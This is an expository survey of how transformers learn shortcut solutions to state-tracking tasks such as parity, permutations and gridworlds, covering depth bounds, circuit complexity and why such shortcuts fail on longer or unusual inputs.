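# Statistical costs of shortcut solutions in transformers: generalisation to longer sequences and sample efficiency

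## Sequential tasks and two ways of solving them

A shortcut solution lets a neural network reach the result of a long step-by-step computation in far fewer consecutive steps than the computation seems to need. Shortcuts matter most for transformers, the networks behind most current language models, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and often reads inputs thousands of times longer than that number. Shortcuts make transformers fast, but a network that learns one may need more training examples than one that works step by step, and it may fail on inputs longer than any it saw in training.

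Most of the research uses small artificial tasks that test state tracking, in which a series of events changes the state of something and the model has to report the current state. Following a chess game from the written moves requires state tracking, and so does working out what a variable holds on line 40 of a program. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a guessing game, in which a player who has heard that the hidden number is above 50 should not guess 25 next.

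### Semiautomata

The mathematical form of such a task is a semiautomaton. It has a finite set of states Q, a finite set of input symbols Σ, and a fixed rule δ that gives the next state from the current state and the current symbol. If σ_t is the symbol at position t and q_t is the state after it, then

q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t),

starting from some given state q_0. (A full automaton adds a rule that turns states into outputs, such as "accept" or "reject".) Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, ask a network to take in the symbols σ_1 to σ_T and put out the states q_1 to q_T. They say that the network simulates the semiautomaton at length T if it gets every state right on every possible sequence of that length.

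The simplest interesting case is parity, the question of whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The state is 0 if the number of ones so far is even and 1 if it is odd. Reading a 0 leaves the state unchanged, and reading a 1 flips it. Starting from state 0, the input 0 1 1 0 1 produces the states 0 1 0 0 1. The last state is 1 because the input contains three ones.

In the permutation task the state is an order of objects. Take three objects, A B C, and two input symbols: "swap", which exchanges the first two objects, and "cycle", which moves the last object to the front. The input swap, cycle, swap then gives

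A B C → B A C → C B A → B C A.

There are six possible orders, so this semiautomaton (S3) has six states. Shuffling the input doesn't change its parity, which depends only on the number of ones, but it can change the result here. Swap then cycle takes A B C to C B A, while cycle then swap takes it to A C B.

With five objects (S5), there are 120 possible orders. Many other state-tracking problems, including simulating finite automata and evaluating Boolean expressions, can be converted into permutation problems with five or more objects. This follows from a 1986 result by David Barrington, and it is why Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) chose permutations as their test case in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, showed how to write any sequence of five-object permutations as a sequence of chess moves. The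 moves are all legal if one ignores the rule that repeated positions lead to a draw. A method that could track the board through every such game could therefore also solve S5.

These tasks can be roughly ranked by the kind of variable update they would require in a program. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes four kinds, from easiest to hardest: setting a variable once and never changing it, overwriting it with a new value, computing its new value from its old one (x = x + 5), and swapping it with another variable. Parity is of the third kind and S5 of the fourth.

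### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network has almost the same form as the equation above. It keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state h, and at each position it applies one learned update g to the old hidden state and the new input u:

h_t = g(h_{t−1}, u_t).

The network applies the same g at every position, so it has only one rule to learn, however long the input. It can simulate any semiautomaton as long as g can represent δ. However, it is slow, because each update cannot start until the previous one has finished. A sequence of length T therefore takes T sequential steps, and this number is the depth of the computation.

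A transformer handles all positions at once. It turns each input symbol into a vector, adds information about the symbol's position, and passes the vectors through L layers. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, mixes information between positions. For each position, it scores the vectors at that position and the earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and takes the weighted average. Equal weights give a plain average over everything so far, while a single weight close to 1 gives nearly a copy from one position. The second part, a small feedforward network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms the vector at each position separately.

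A transformer uses the same weights at every position in a layer, but different weights in each layer. If it learned to perform one state update in its third layer, it would have to learn the update again to perform it in its fourth. A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, so it only has to learn the update once.

Depth in a transformer is proportional to L, regardless of input length, and L is usually much smaller than T. DeepSeek (2026) built its V4-Pro model with 61 layers and a context of one million tokens (words or pieces of words), which is more than 16,000 tokens per layer. A transformer could imitate a recurrent network by performing the first update in layer one, the second in layer two, and so on, but 61 layers would then cover only 61 updates. Mozer and colleagues describe the result as a state that moves deeper into the stack with each input until no layers remain.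 To handle more updates in a single pass, a transformer needs another way to compute the state.

### One parity problem, solved twice

Parity has an easy one. Take the string 1 0 1 1 0 1.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| State, flipped at each 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ones counted so far | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Count modulo 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

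The first method, the iterative solution, starts in state 0 and reads the string from left to right, flipping the state at each 1 and keeping it at each 0. Each state depends on the one before it, so six bits take six consecutive steps.

The second method adds up the bits and keeps the remainder after division by 2. The total is 4 and the remainder is 0, so the number of ones is even. Repeating this for the first bit, the first two bits, the first three, and so on gives all six states. No sum depends on another, so they can all be computed at the same time. Attention with equal weights adds the bits (up to a scale factor, since it computes an average) and the MLP reduces the total modulo 2, so one transformer layer is enough in principle to implement this shortcut solution.

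The final rows are the same, but the two methods store different intermediate values. The iterative solution stores only a 0 or a 1 at each step, while the shortcut stores a count that can be as large as the length of the string.

Liu and colleagues formally define a shortcut to a semiautomaton as a series of networks, one for each length T, that simulate it exactly and whose depth is o(T). This means that depth divided by length shrinks towards zero as sequences get longer. A depth of 5 at every length qualifies, as does a depth that grows like the logarithm or the square root of T, but a depth of T/2 does not.

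The depth condition alone allows some useless constructions. A very wide network of constant depth could store the answer to every possible input, but for bit strings of length 100 this takes about 10^30 entries. A network could also use √T layers that each perform √T consecutive updates, which also takes exponential width unless the network exploits some structure in the task. Liu and colleagues therefore look for shortcuts whose width grows at most polynomially with the sequence length, the number of states and the number of symbols.

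The definition also allows a different network at each length, so a shortcut for length 100 may have nothing in common with one for length 200. The definition does not guarantee that a network trained at length 100 will work at length 200.

### Two meanings of "shortcut"

In most writing on machine learning, "shortcut" is a term of criticism. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) uses it for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. One example is an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them and fails when the cow is on a beach. Another is a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans by identifying the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scan, and using that hospital's pneumonia rate. A feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general is a *spurious*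 shortcut.

A shortcut solution in the computational sense contains no such mistake. For example, adding the bits of a string and reducing the sum modulo 2 always gives the correct parity. On their project page, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this kind of shortcut desirable because it saves sequential steps.

The two senses are easy to confuse because research on closely related questions uses both. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark built from 10 million real games, is meant to test whether models learn the rules of movement or "shortcuts from common human positions". This is the spurious sense of the word. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) likewise pairs the word with "shallow heuristics".

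As Liu and colleagues point out, though, a computational shortcut that a network has only partly learned can behave like a spurious one. In the parity example, counting the ones works only if the network has learned the right remainder for every count it will meet, and some counts may hardly ever appear in training. A network that has learned the remainders only for common counts looks perfect on ordinary test strings but fails on unusual ones. This resembles the failure to recognise a cow on a beach, but that failure comes from relying on grass, which doesn't define a cow. The number of ones does determine the parity, and the network fails here because it hasn't finished learning the last step, which converts the count to a remainder.

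### Testing and counting examples

Ordinary tests would not reveal that fault. In-distribution testing uses new examples drawn in the same way as the training examples. If training used random strings of 40 bits, each bit equally likely to be 0 or 1, the test does too. Such a test can still be demanding, because there are about a trillion such strings and training includes very few of them. But it gives little evidence of how the network performs on inputs that the sampling method rarely or never produces.

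Length generalisation means giving correct answers on sequences longer than any in training. Out-of-distribution tests can measure this, or they can keep the length at 40 and raise the share of ones.

Sample complexity is the number of training examples needed to reach a stated accuracy. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) measures it as N*, the size of the smallest training set with which at least one of several training runs brings the error on fresh in-distribution examples below a fixed threshold. The runs differ in their random starting point and learning rate (the size of the adjustments made during training). Because only one run has to succeed, N* can be lower than the number of examples a typical run needs. N* also depends on the training method as well as the network, so a better method could lower it.

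Poor length generalisation and high sample complexity are separate problems, but the first can lead to the second. Ebrahimi and colleagues accept that, in principle, failure on longer inputs does no harm if the training data covers every length the model will meet in use. But they argue that nobody knows how much data is "enough", or how fast the amount grows with sequence length and the number of states.

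### Three kinds of supervision

The amount of data needed also depends on what information each example includes. Ebrahimi and colleagues compare three formats and illustrate them with addition modulo 5, where the state is the remainder when the running total is divided by 5. For the input 2 1 0 3 4, the states are 2, 3, 3, 1 and 0.

| Format | Correct output supplied in training |
|---|---|
| Outcome supervision | 0, after the whole input |
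| Chain-of-thought supervision | 2 3 3 1 0, written out in order after the whole input |
| Aligned state supervision | 2 at the first number, 3 at the second, 3 at the third, 1 at the fourth, 0 at the fifth |

Under outcome supervision, the model has to learn on its own that running totals are useful. The other two formats supply the same five states, but they differ in what a transformer can read while it works. With chain-of-thought supervision, each state the model writes becomes part of its input. To produce the fourth state, it can look up the third state (3) and the fourth number (3), add them, and write 1. Each state takes only one small addition, so a shallow network can carry out an iterative solution this way, although it needs a sequential step for every state.

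In aligned state supervision, the correct states serve only as targets, so the transformer must compute the fifth state from the five input numbers within its L layers, without reading the fourth state as an input. The same format suits a recurrent network, because the target at each position is what the network's hidden state should contain at that point. Ebrahimi and colleagues call the format "Aligned Chain-of-Thought", which can mislead because the model doesn't write a chain that it could read later.

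### The trade-off as first stated

Liu and colleagues proved that every semiautomaton has a shortcut whose depth grows only as log T, and that many have one of constant depth. For a million symbols, log T is about 20, whereas a recurrent network needs a million consecutive updates. On parallel hardware, this saves a lot of time in both training and use.

But Liu and colleagues also described "a statistical penalty for learning recurrent computations with a non-recurrent architecture". Transformers can represent exact shortcuts, so any penalty must come from which solution training finds, and from how many examples, and of what kind, it needs to find a good one. Liu and colleagues based the claim on experiments and did not prove that every shortcut carries such a penalty. They concluded that neither recurrent networks nor transformers are better in every respect, even on these elementary problems,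 and left open whether a practical architecture could combine the speed of transformers with the reliability of recurrent networks.

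## How a shallow transformer does sequential work in parallel

Counting the ones in a string gives its parity because their order doesn't matter. Order does matter in the permutation task, so a shortcut has to track something other than a count. Liu and colleagues proved that shortcuts exist by choosing a transformer's weights by hand so that it gives the right state on every input. Each of their four constructions stores a quantity in place of the state, and that quantity determines how many layers the network needs and how wide they must be.

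### Combining rules in pairs

The most general construction is an associative scan, a parallel method that combines neighbouring steps in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. It works for every semiautomaton because it treats each input symbol as a rule that assigns a next state to every possible current state. "Swap", for example, gives a next order for each of the six possible orders of three objects. Applying one rule after another gives a new rule of the same kind, and the grouping does not affect the result as long as the rules stay in order. This property, called associativity, lets the network combine the fifth and sixth inputs before it has computed the state after the first four.

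The eight inputs in this example are swap, cycle, cycle, swap, cycle, swap, cycle, cycle. The table shows what each rule does to A B C. Every position combines its rule with the rule one place back in round 1, two places back in round 2, and four places back in round 3.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | swap | cycle | cycle | swap | cycle | swap | cycle | cycle |
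| Rule for this input | BAC | CAB | CAB | BAC | CAB | BAC | CAB | CAB |
| Round 1: up to 2 inputs | BAC | CBA | BCA | ACB | CBA | ACB | CBA | BCA |
| Round 2: up to 4 inputs | BAC | CBA | ACB | CAB | ACB | ABC | ABC | CBA |
| Round 3: up to 8 inputs | BAC | CBA | ACB | CAB | BCA | CBA | ACB | BAC |

After round 2, position 8 holds CBA, so inputs 5 to 8 together reverse the order. Position 4 holds CAB, the effect of inputs 1 to 4. Reversing C A B gives B A C, the correct final order. The last row contains all eight states, which a recurrent network would need eight consecutive updates to compute.

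Each round takes one transformer layer with two attention heads (copies of the attention step that run side by side). One head copies the rule at the current position, and the other copies the rule 1, 2, 4 or more places back, depending on the layer. The MLP then combines the two rules. Liu and colleagues represent positions as points on a circle, so that stepping back a fixed distance is a rotation by a fixed angle. This lets a head pick out exactly one position.

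In general, a rule is a list of |Q| entries, one for each state the semiautomaton might start from. Combining two rules means using the entries of one list to look up entries in the other, which takes an MLP of width proportional to |Q|². A table of every pair of rules would be much larger, with about 2.2 billion entries for six states.

The number of layers is log₂ T rounded up, so eight inputs need 3 layers and a hundred need 7. The MLP's width doesn't depend on T. The same MLP works in every layer, although each layer would have to learn it separately during training.

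### Turning an average into a count

Parity needs only one layer, but attention with equal weights gives an average, which doesn't determine parity. The sequences 1 0 and 1 0 1 0 both average 1/2, but the first has an odd number of ones and the second has an even number.

Liu and colleagues solve this by adding a token with value 0 before the input. At position t, this token's score is log(2T − t), where T is the input length, and every real input scores 0. Attention exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the total, so the extra token receives a weight of (2T − t)/2T and each of the t inputs receives 1/2T. The output is therefore the number of 1s so far divided by 2T, with the same divisor at every position. For the string 1 0 1 1 0 1, T is 6, so the output is 1/12 at position 2, where the extra token's weight is 10/12, and 4/12 at position 6, where its weight is 6/12.

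The MLP still has to convert these values into remainders. It uses ReLU units, which output zero below a threshold and rise linearly above it. Four such units can form a bump that is non-zero only near one chosen value. Liu and colleagues use one bump for each possible total and set its height to that total's remainder. Counting modulo n over T inputs can produce up to nT different totals, so the MLP has 4nT units. For parity, where n = 2, that is 800 units at length 100 and 8 million at length one million.

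This MLP is a lookup table in which the bump for each count has its own weights, so learning the right weights for a count of 37 doesn't help with a count of 38. The network doesn't represent the general rule that odd and even counts alternate, so it has to learn the remainder for each count separately. A single hidden layer must get wider as the maximum count grows, however its units are arranged, because each ReLU unit adds only one bend to the function and parity changes direction at nearly every count.

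The width would not have to grow with T if the transformer used a periodic activation function, such as a sine wave, which standard transformers don't have. A wave that repeats every two counts gives the parity of any count, however large.

Several counters can run side by side in the same layer. Together they can simulate every semiautomaton whose inputs are reversible and can be reordered without changing the result.

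### Counters and memory in a cascade

Permutations of three objects don't meet that condition, but two counters can handle them if one uses the other's output. Repeated cycling takes A B C to C A B, then to B C A, and then back to the start. Number these orders 0, 1 and 2. Swapping the first two objects in each gives B A C, A C B and C B A, which get the same numbers. The state is then a number from 0 to 2 plus a flag for whether there have been an odd number of swaps so far. A swap flips the flag and leaves the number alone. A cycle adds 1 to the number if there have been an even number of swaps and subtracts 1 if there have been an odd number.

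The same eight inputs then look like this:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | swap | cycle | cycle | swap | cycle | swap | cycle | cycle |
| Swaps so far, modulo 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Signed step | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Sum of steps, modulo 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Order | BAC | CBA | ACB | CAB | BCA | CBA | ACB | BAC |

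Finding the flag is a parity problem. An MLP can then use the flags to give each cycle its sign, and a second counter can add up the signed steps. The number of layers does not depend on the number of inputs. In their slides, Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with a car that can drive forward or make a U-turn on a circular road. The parity of the U-turns gives the car's direction, and the signed sum of its moves gives its position.

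In 1965 Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved that every semiautomaton breaks down into a cascade, a chain of simpler machines in which each machine's input depends on the original symbol and the states of the machines before it. Liu and colleagues compare this to factorising an integer into primes. The basic parts are memory units and reversible machines that cannot be broken down further. A semiautomaton is *solvable* if all its reversible parts are counters.

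A memory unit, or flip-flop, stores the last symbol written to it and ignores "do nothing" inputs. One attention head can simulate it by giving later positions higher scores and subtracting a penalty from the scores of do-nothing positions, so that nearly all of the weight falls on the most recent write. The MLP doesn't need to grow with the sequence length T. However, Liu and colleagues mention in the slides a trained flip-flop model that made no errors in tests at length 100 but failed on longer inputs.

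Together, these parts give a transformer for any solvable semiautomaton, with a depth of O(|Q|² log |Q|) that doesn't depend on T. This general bound is very loose. For six states it gives more than 200 layers, whereas the associative scan needs only 20 for a million inputs. Particular cases can need far fewer layers than the bound. For example, joining two counters gives a four-layer solution for three objects. Width is a bigger problem than depth, because its bound includes a term that grows doubly exponentially with the number of states and a term proportional to T that comes from the counters' lookup tables.

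The Krohn-Rhodes theorem guarantees that a decomposition exists, but a network still has to find it. This could be hard for an unfamiliar semiautomaton, since related problems are PSPACE-hard (at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory).

### A walk between two walls

The fourth construction is for one particular kind of semiautomaton, a "gridworld" in which a walker moves left or right along a row of n places and stays put when a wall blocks the move. Adding up the moves gives the wrong position as soon as the walker hits a wall. It also seems impossible to know whether a move hits a wall without knowing the previous position. Liu and colleagues give this example, with four places and a start at place 1:

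| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | L | R | L | L | R | R | R | R | L | L |
| Sum ignoring walls | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| True place | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

We can find the walker's place at step 10 without following the walk by going back from step 10 until the sums have taken four different values. Here that means going back to step 5, which gives the values −1, 0, 1 and 2. The sum rose by 3, the full length of the row, from its lowest value at step 5 to its highest at step 8. So wherever the walker stood at step 5, it must have been against the right wall, at place 4, by step 8. Moves before this last contact with a wall no longer matter, and the sum has fallen by 2 since then, so the walker is at place 2 at step 10.

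A transformer can do this for all steps at once in two layers. The first layer adds up the moves, using the same extra token as the parity construction. The second has 2n − 1 attention heads, each finding the last time the sum differed from its current value by a particular amount. An MLP compares those times, identifies the wall and adds the moves made since then. Two layers are enough for any T and n if the MLP can use max-pooling, which picks the largest of several numbers. Without max-pooling, the MLP needs more layers or a width that grows exponentially with n.

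The four constructions compare as follows.

| Construction | Works for | Stored in place of the state | Transformer layers | MLP width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associative scan | every semiautomaton | combined rule for a stretch of inputs | log₂ T | proportional to the square of the number of states |
| Counter modulo n | reversible inputs whose order doesn't matter | total so far | 1 | 4nT |
| Cascade | solvable semiautomata | totals and most recent writes | independent of T | grows in proportion to T, and very fast with the number of states |
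| Gridworld | walks between two walls | sum ignoring walls, and when it last took nearby values | 2 | grows in proportion to T |

Only the scan avoids an MLP that grows with input length, but its depth grows instead. The gridworld solution has the same weakness as the counter because its first MLP must convert each possible sum separately unless it has a periodic activation.

### Why five objects are harder

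The group of permutations of four objects is solvable, but the group for five objects, S5, is not, because its 60 even permutations (those that an even number of swaps can produce) form a group that no cascade of counters can reproduce. A constant-depth transformer for S5 would therefore need a different method, and a result from complexity theory suggests that no such method exists.

The argument compares two classes of problems, defined by the circuits that can solve them. NC¹ contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a depth proportional to log T, if each gate takes a bounded number of inputs and the number of gates grows at most polynomially. In TC⁰ the depth must stay constant, but gates can take any number of inputs, and circuits can also use majority gates, which output 1 if most of their inputs are 1. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Most specialists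 believe that NC¹ is strictly larger, but this is unproven. According to *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, as of 2024 nobody had proved that any polynomial-time problem lies outside TC⁰.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) showed that transformers of fixed depth stay within TC⁰ if they store each number with O(log T) bits. Most of the arithmetic in a layer involves only a few short numbers at a time, so small circuits can handle it. Attention also adds T numbers, which majority gates can do at constant depth. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended the result to precision far beyond anything practical.

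Barrington proved in 1986 that S5 is as hard as any problem in NC¹. His proof uses two reorderings, a and b, in a sequence that performs a, then b, then undoes a, then undoes b. If either one is missing, the other is undone and nothing changes. If both are present, the objects can end up in a new order, because doing a before b can give a different result from doing b before a. The sequence therefore acts as an AND gate. With five objects, a and b can be chosen so that the result is a reordering of the same type, which can then serve as an input to another gate. In a solvable group, such as the permutations of four objects, repeating this construction eventually produces only sequences that change nothing. Each level of gates makes the sequence four times longer, so a circuit of depth log T becomes a permutation problem of length polynomial in T.

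If a constant-depth transformer could solve S5 at every length, all of NC¹ would therefore be in TC⁰. Liu and colleagues state that, unless TC⁰ = NC¹, no transformer with constant depth, polynomial width and O(log T) bits of precision can simulate any non-solvable semiautomaton at large T. If the two classes differ, a polynomial-width solution for these semiautomata needs a depth that grows with T, though possibly more slowly than the log T depth of the associative scan.

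This has become a standard way to argue that transformers benefit from writing out intermediate steps. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) and *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) both rely on such permutation problems being complete for NC¹, meaning that every other problem in the class reduces to them. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) gives a weak analogue from ordinary language, phrases like "the child of the enemy of Ann", where each step roughly permutes the people the phrase might refer to.

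The bound applies only as T grows without limit, so it doesn't rule out a 12-layer network solving S5 at length 100, where the scan needs only 7 layers. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* notes that its own result has the same limitation for short inputs.

### Width when there is almost no depth

The lower bound allows any polynomial width. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) studies how much width a very shallow network needs to combine k elements of a group (a set of reversible operations, such as permutations or additions modulo n). The shallowest network in the paper has no attention, only a single hidden layer that takes in all k inputs at once and applies a polynomial of degree k.

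To combine the inputs, this network has to multiply numbers, although its units can only add numbers and raise the sum to a power. For two inputs the solution is the identity

z₁z₂ = [(z₁ + z₂)² − (z₁ − z₂)²] / 4.

For k inputs, the corresponding formula runs over all 2^k combinations of plus and minus signs. For addition modulo n, the required width is (k + 1) · 2^(k−1) · ⌊n/2⌋, where ⌊n/2⌋ is n/2 rounded down. With n = 5, this is 12 units for two inputs, 11,264 for ten and about 22 million for twenty. Marchetti and colleagues checked the formula against 2,205 training runs with different group sizes, widths and sequence lengths, which agreed with it. They also proved that networks of this type cannot, in general, avoid exponential growth.

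They then showed that more sequential steps remove the problem. A recurrent network can combine the inputs one at a time in k steps, with a width that doesn't depend on k. A deep feedforward network can combine them in pairs in log k layers, as an associative scan does.

The need for exponentially many units depends on the type of unit as well as on the lack of depth. A single hidden layer of ReLU units can compute the parity of k bits with roughly k units, by adding up the bits and looking up whether the sum is odd or even. The result of Marchetti and colleagues is better read as describing a network that combines all its inputs at once, without using an intermediate quantity such as a count.

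### Whether training finds the shortcuts

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them. Liu and colleagues tested whether it does on 19 semiautomata, including counters modulo 2 to 8, permutations of four and five objects, gridworlds with four and nine places, and nested brackets of two kinds. They trained transformers similar to GPT-2, with 1 to 16 layers, on random sequences of length 100, giving the correct state at every position (aligned state supervision). The paper's main text gives the number of training sequences as no more than a million, while its appendix gives a range of 600,000 to 5 million. Either number is a tiny fraction of the more than 10^30 possible inputs, so the networks could not have memorised the answers.

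With enough layers, the best of 20 runs reached more than 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same length for each of the 19 semiautomata. No network had more than 16 layers, so none could have performed 100 updates one per layer.

| Task | Fewest layers at which the best run passed 99% | Median accuracy of the 20 runs at that depth |
|---|---|---|
| Nested brackets | 1 | 98.8% |
| Gridworld, nine places | 2 | 100% |
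| Parity | 2 | 83.0% |
| Permutations of three objects | 5 | 81.3% |
| Even permutations of five objects | 7 | 77.2% |
| Permutations of four objects | 13 | 91.0% |
| Permutations of five objects | 13 | 91.2% |

(Liu and colleagues list the three-object task as the dihedral group D₆, the rotations and reflections of a triangle, which has the same structure.)

Training was unreliable. A one-layer solution exists for parity, yet half of the two-layer networks scored 83% or less, when guessing would give 50%. Extra layers didn't reliably help, and the median for parity was still only 86.4% at 12 layers. Accuracy sometimes fell as training continued, and training on sequences longer than 100 became too unstable and took too much compute to pursue. Accuracy is measured per position, so a score of 99% still means about one wrong state per sequence on average.

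Harder tasks generally needed more layers, as the theory predicts, but the number of layers didn't separate solvable from non-solvable tasks. Permutations of four and five objects both needed 13 layers, although only the permutations of four have a constant-depth solution. The even permutations of four objects needed 10 layers, more than the even permutations of five, which contain them. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger group may be easier to learn because its states give the network more information during training. Testing the theory would require measuring how the necessary depth changes with sequence length, which they did not attempt.

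They also don't claim that the trained networks use the constructions from their proofs. The clearest match is in the gridworld, where a head in the first layer of a trained four-layer network spread its attention evenly, as a sum requires, and heads in the last layer picked out the steps at which the walker was at a wall. According to slides by Liu and colleagues, the network found this solution before they did. They also note in the slides that a network trained on a task like the reversible car did not seem to compute the direction by parity. Some language models that Li and colleagues trained on permutations showed signs of an associative algorithm, and others showed signs of a variant that also uses parity. Marchetti and colleagues consider it an open question when training leads a transformer to an algebraic shortcut, such as a cascade of counters, and when it leads to combining inputs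 in pairs or one at a time.

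## Why shortcuts fail on rare and unseen inputs

A trained shortcut can be right on nearly every random string of 100 symbols and still fail on unusual strings of the same length. Experiments suggest two causes. The network may not have learned to handle intermediate values, such as counts, that rarely occurred in training. Its attention may also retrieve the wrong item when the input is crowded or the right item is far back.

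### Counts that training rarely reaches

Because a counting network learns the remainder for each count separately, it matters how often each count occurs in training. With 100 fair coin flips, the number of ones averages 50 and has a standard deviation of 5. In a million such strings, the expected number that end with each count is:

| Final count of ones | 50 | 60 | 65 | 70 | 72 | 74 | 75 or more |
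|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected strings per million | 79,600 | 10,800 | 864 | 23 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The chance of 75 or more ones is about 2.8 in 10 million, so roughly three out of four training sets of this size contain no such string. Giving the correct state at every position doesn't help with these high counts, because the running count never falls and a string that ends below 75 never reached 75. It does help with low counts, because nearly every string reaches at least 30 and passes through every lower count on the way. If training gave only the final answer, a count of 20 would be as rare as a count of 80.

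At length 200, the count of ones averages 100, and more than 99.9% of strings contain at least 75. Nearly every final answer then depends on a count that rarely appeared in training, which is one reason accuracy falls on longer sequences.

The iterative solution has only four cases to learn: state 0 or 1, combined with input 0 or 1. A single fair-coin string of length 100 uses each case about 25 times. Strings with 95% ones use the same four cases, as do strings of 10,000 bits. Even the permutation task with five objects is well covered. The version Liu and colleagues used has 120 states and eight input symbols, so 960 cases. A million strings of length 100 contain 100 million updates, or about 100,000 per case.

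The associative scan should not have this problem with parity either. Its combined rules are all either "keep the state" or "flip it", so each layer has only four combinations to learn, and fair-coin strings contain plenty of each. The difficulty therefore comes from counting, which a parallel solution doesn't have to do. Liu and colleagues suggest that the scan might be a starting point for shortcuts that still work when the input distribution changes, but they did not build such a shortcut.

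### Changing the share of ones

Liu and colleagues tested whether parity networks have this weakness. They trained eight-layer transformers on 40-bit fair-coin strings, with the correct state given at every position. They tested on strings of the same length but varied the probability of a one from 5% to 95%, and averaged the results over 25 training runs.

The transformers' accuracy fell sharply as the probability of a one moved away from 50%. An LSTM (long short-term memory network, a recurrent network with learned gates that control what its hidden state keeps) stayed perfectly accurate at every probability tested. The most extreme tests were far outside the training data. At 95%, a string has 38 ones on average, and fewer than one in a billion fair-coin strings of the same length have that many.

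Accuracy, measured separately for each number of ones, fell as that number moved away from 20, the average in training. This fits the idea that the networks count. But accuracy was worse for low counts than for high ones. A simple table of counts can't explain this, because the running count in almost every training string passes through the low values.

Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the networks had learned counts together with positions. In training, a count of 3 usually occurs near the start of the string. When each bit is a fair coin flip, only about one string in 100 million still has three or fewer ones at position 40, but such low counts are common when 5% of the bits are ones. When Liu and colleagues shifted the position numbers by a random amount during training, accuracy at low counts improved significantly. A network that ties counts to positions needs training data that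 covers many more cases, because a 40-bit string has 41 possible final counts but 860 possible combinations of position and running count.

This evidence is indirect, because nobody located a count inside these networks and another solution that depended on the number of ones might fail in the same way. However, the failure doesn't seem inherent to transformers, since one that wrote out each state and had a built-in bias toward recent symbols also kept perfect accuracy at every share of ones.

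### A memory of one bit

Transformers also make errors on a task that requires no counting. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) tested whether transformers can remember a single bit. Each string is a series of instructions, each paired with a bit. "Write" stores its bit, and "ignore" has no effect. After "read", the model has to give the stored bit. For example, after write 0, ignore 1, write 1, ignore 0, ignore 0, read, the correct answer is 1.

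This is a version of the memory unit in the Krohn-Rhodes cascade. A two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer can solve it. The first layer connects each bit to its instruction, and the second finds the latest write.

Every string had 512 symbols, or 256 instructions. In the training strings, 80% of the instructions were ignores, 10% were writes and 10% were reads. Two further tests kept this length but changed the proportions.

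| | Training | Sparse test | Dense test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore instructions | 80% | 98% | 10% |
| Average number of writes in a string | 26 | 3.5 | 115 |
| Chance that the last write is more than 100 instructions back (for a read late in the string) | 1 in 38,000 | more than 1 in 3 | almost zero |

The main model was a transformer with six layers and 19 million parameters, trained on 160,000 strings. Liu and colleagues trained it 500 times and also tried many other sizes and settings. Nearly all the trained models made no errors in 26,508 reads on new strings from the training distribution, but most made some errors on the sparse and dense tests. The error rate on these tests varied widely with the initial weights and the order of the training data, and it could rise again during a training run that looked stable on ordinary strings.

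A one-layer LSTM with 133,000 parameters made no errors on either test in any of 100 runs, using a twentieth of the training strings.

The transformers did not rely only on a short window of recent symbols. If they had, they would have had to guess whenever the last write was far away, yet most of their answers on sparse strings were correct. A short window also wouldn't explain the errors on dense strings, where the last write is usually only an instruction or two back. Liu and colleagues call these sporadic errors "attention glitches" and think several mechanisms cause them.

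### Attention that spreads too thin

One mechanism is dilution. Softmax, the formula that turns attention scores into weights, gives even low-scoring positions some weight. If the right position scores 5 and n other positions score 0, the right one receives a weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + n), or about 148/(148 + n), which falls as n grows.

| Other positions (n) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the right position | 94% | 60% | 13% |

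To keep the attention weight constant, the lead must grow by 2.3 each time n grows tenfold. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) gives the general rule that the lead divided by the temperature must exceed about log n. The temperature divides every score before the exponential, so a lower temperature makes attention more selective. A trained network's parameters are fixed, which limits how large the lead can be. Liu and colleagues proved that if all scores lie between −σ and σ, no position can receive nearly all of the attention weight once the input length reaches about e^(2σ).

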